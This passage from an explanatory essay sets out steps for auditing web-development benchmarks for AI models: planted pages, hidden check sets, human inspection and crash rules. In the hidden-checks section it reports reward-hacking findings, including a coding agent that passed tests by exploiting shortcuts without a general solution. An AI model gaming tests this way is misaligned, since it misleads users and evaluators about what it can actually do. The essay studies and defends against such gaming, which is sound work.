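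These comparisons should use individual pages, because strong models tend to do well on everything. In *WebCraftBench*, for instance, appearance and usability were much less closely related across pages than across models. A check that adds nothing now may become useful later. If developers tune a model to one contrast tool, a second tool may start to give different results from the first, so benchmark makers should keep running the second tool even if it no longer affects the score.

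### 4. Plant good and bad pages

The next step is to run the benchmark on pages made to mislead its checks and count the wrong verdicts. Some of these pages should pass the published checks but be bad, such as a planner that cuts off Sunday on a phone, or one whose photographs all have the alternative text "image". Others should be good but likely to fail, such as a planner whose "Add recipe" button says "Put on the menu". Someone who didn't write the checks should make these pages, since the author of an overflow test may never have thought of a table that is cut off.

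Planted submissions can reveal basic mistakes with little effort. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites a report that τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, counted empty responses as successes. A single planted empty response could have revealed the error.

The makers should also look at the total scores of the planted pages. Suppose preference counts for half of the total and five equally weighted checks for the other half. A blank page with a heading fails only the end-to-end test, so it gets 80 on the checks. With a preference score of 0, its total is 40. A working planner that passes only the end-to-end test gets 20 on the checks. With a preference score of 50, its total is 35. The blank page scores higher, so this formula needs a gate.

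If the benchmark judges 30 planted pages correctly, its error rate on such pages could still be close to 10%. Planted pages also can't show how common each fault is among the pages that models build, and they cover only faults that somebody thought of.

### 5. Keep some checks hidden

Split the checks at random into a published set and a hidden set, then compare each model's scores on the two. Here are invented figures for two versions of a model:

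| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published checks | 70 | 95 | 25 |
| Hidden checks | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Gap | 0 | 21 | |

The two sets were equally hard for the old version, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the new gap. Most of the improvement seems to be specific to the published checks. For example, the new version's planners may fit a phone 390 pixels wide, the width used in the published check, but still overflow at 360. Anyone who saw only the published score would greatly overestimate the progress.

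*SpecBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in long programming tasks. Both weak and strong models scored near the maximum on the public tests, and only the held-out tests showed a clear difference between them. Stronger models tended to have a smaller gap between their public and held-out scores, but even the strongest model had a gap.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to prove that a model gamed the tests. A careless mistake can produce the same result. A model can also game the tests without creating a gap between its visible and hidden scores. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which the coding agent Claude Code passed both sets of tests by exploiting a shortcut, without writing a fully general solution. A large gap still matters to someone choosing a model, because the published score is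 too high whatever the cause.

The hidden set also has to be large enough. With 100 pass-or-fail results in each set, the rise from 70 to 74 could easily be chance, but the gap between 95 and 74 almost certainly isn't.

Hidden checks gradually lose their value as developers use them. If a developer can submit 50 versions of a model and see each one's hidden score, picking the best version tunes the model to those checks. Bean and colleagues describe this effect for benchmarks in general and note that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Benchmark makers can slow this by limiting submissions and replacing the hidden checks in each edition.

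### 6. Have people inspect a sample

People should try a random sample of the pages, including some that passed, without seeing the scores. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, using two independent groups of people. Because the sample contained only failures, the audit could estimate how often the benchmarks wrongly failed an agent, but not how often they wrongly passed one.

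Another invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pages pass a check, and people inspect 50 passes and 50 failures.

| Verdict of the check | Pages | Inspected | Wrong verdicts found | Estimated wrong verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 900 | 50 | 5 | 90 |
| Failed | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

The failures have twice the error rate, but most of the errors are among the passes.

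The inspectors' criteria matter as much as the choice of pages. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 scores for each rule-based metric in *WebCoderBench* to make sure that the software worked as expected. This catches programming mistakes, but the overflow test works as expected and still gives 100 points to a planner with Sunday cut off. Inspectors also need to use the page and decide whether the score makes sense.

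Some inspectors should be people who regularly use a screen reader or only a keyboard. They could try to add lentil soup to Tuesday and note anything that slows or stops them. A benchmark would need more of these inspectors than the three blind testers in the study by Huq and colleagues. It would also need people with low vision, who can judge whether pale text is a problem.

Bean and colleagues also recommend analysing why models fail. If most failures on a drag-and-drop feature happen because the browser agent can't drag, the test mainly measures the agent.

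### 7. Decide in advance how crashes count

Makers have to take this step before they score any pages, although it comes last here. They should write down, for instance, that a page that doesn't open gets zero, that a check that doesn't apply is left out, and that a test is rerun if the testing machine crashes. If they make these choices after seeing the results, they could favour a model without meaning to, because every choice helps some models and hurts others.

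Even a few failed deployments can affect a model's score. Nine of the 369 applications that Claude Opus 5 built for *WebCraftBench* failed to deploy, for reasons such as missing files. If the other 360 had an average functional score of 95, counting the nine as zeros would lower the average to 92.7. That 2.3-point drop is most of the gap in functional score between the first and eighth models.

In the OECD handbook's example, it made little difference whether missing figures were counted as zeros or replaced with estimates. The choice may matter more for web pages, where a missing score often means the page is broken. Nobody can list every possible failure in advance, but when a new kind appears, the benchmark's makers can publish the ranking under both rules.

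### What web benchmarks report so far

The table compares the two web benchmarks by Liu and colleagues with this procedure.

| Step | *WebCoderBench* | *WebCraftBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each component | Not found, though outsiders can do it | Not found, though outsiders can do it |
| Compare effective weights | Not found | Not found |
| Ask what each check adds | Not found | Partly, by correlating appearance with usability |
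| Plant pages | Not found | Not found |
| Compare hidden and published checks | Not found; requests and scoring code are private | Not found; requests and code are private |
| Inspect a sample | 50 scores per rule-based metric | Votes, and applications with low code coverage |
| Decide how missing results count | Explains its rule for unscored pages | Keeps applications that it can't instrument |

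Keeping all the tests private makes it harder to tune a model to them, but it leaves no published set whose scores can be compared with the private ones. Liu and colleagues plan to release a second batch of requests for *WebCoderBench*, which would make a comparison possible.

Other benchmarks cover parts of the procedure. Engineers checked the verdicts of *EvoWeb*'s browser agent, and *WebDevJudge* includes tasks that cannot be completed on the page, which is similar to planting bad pages. Nobody seems to have compared a web benchmark's scores on hidden and published checks, or had screen reader users inspect a sample of its pages.

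### Three objections

Hidden checks make a benchmark less transparent. Developers can't see why their model did badly on them, and outsiders can't spot faulty tests. This matters because published tests often turn out to have mistakes. Benchmark makers can reduce the problem by publishing the rules and hiding only the details. For example, everyone could know that a planner has to fit on phones, but not which widths the script will use. Benchmark makers can also publish each hidden set after replacing it, so that outsiders can check the old results.

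Human inspection is slow, but checking only a sample of pages keeps the time manageable. At five minutes each, 200 pages take about 17 hours, though tests with screen readers will probably take longer. Software can help choose what to inspect. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models and fixed rules to look for defects in benchmarks. Experts still have to confirm its findings.

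The third objection is that several rankings leave readers without a single answer. The OECD handbook solves this by keeping one main ranking and showing the range of places each country takes when the method changes. In *WebCoderBench*, GPT-5 High stays first in all four versions from the first step, while MiniMax-M2 is third or fourth. GPT-5-Codex High, ninth in the published ranking, ranges from third to thirteenth (own calculation). Readers still get one ranking, but they can see that GPT-5-Codex High's place in it depends heavily on the method.
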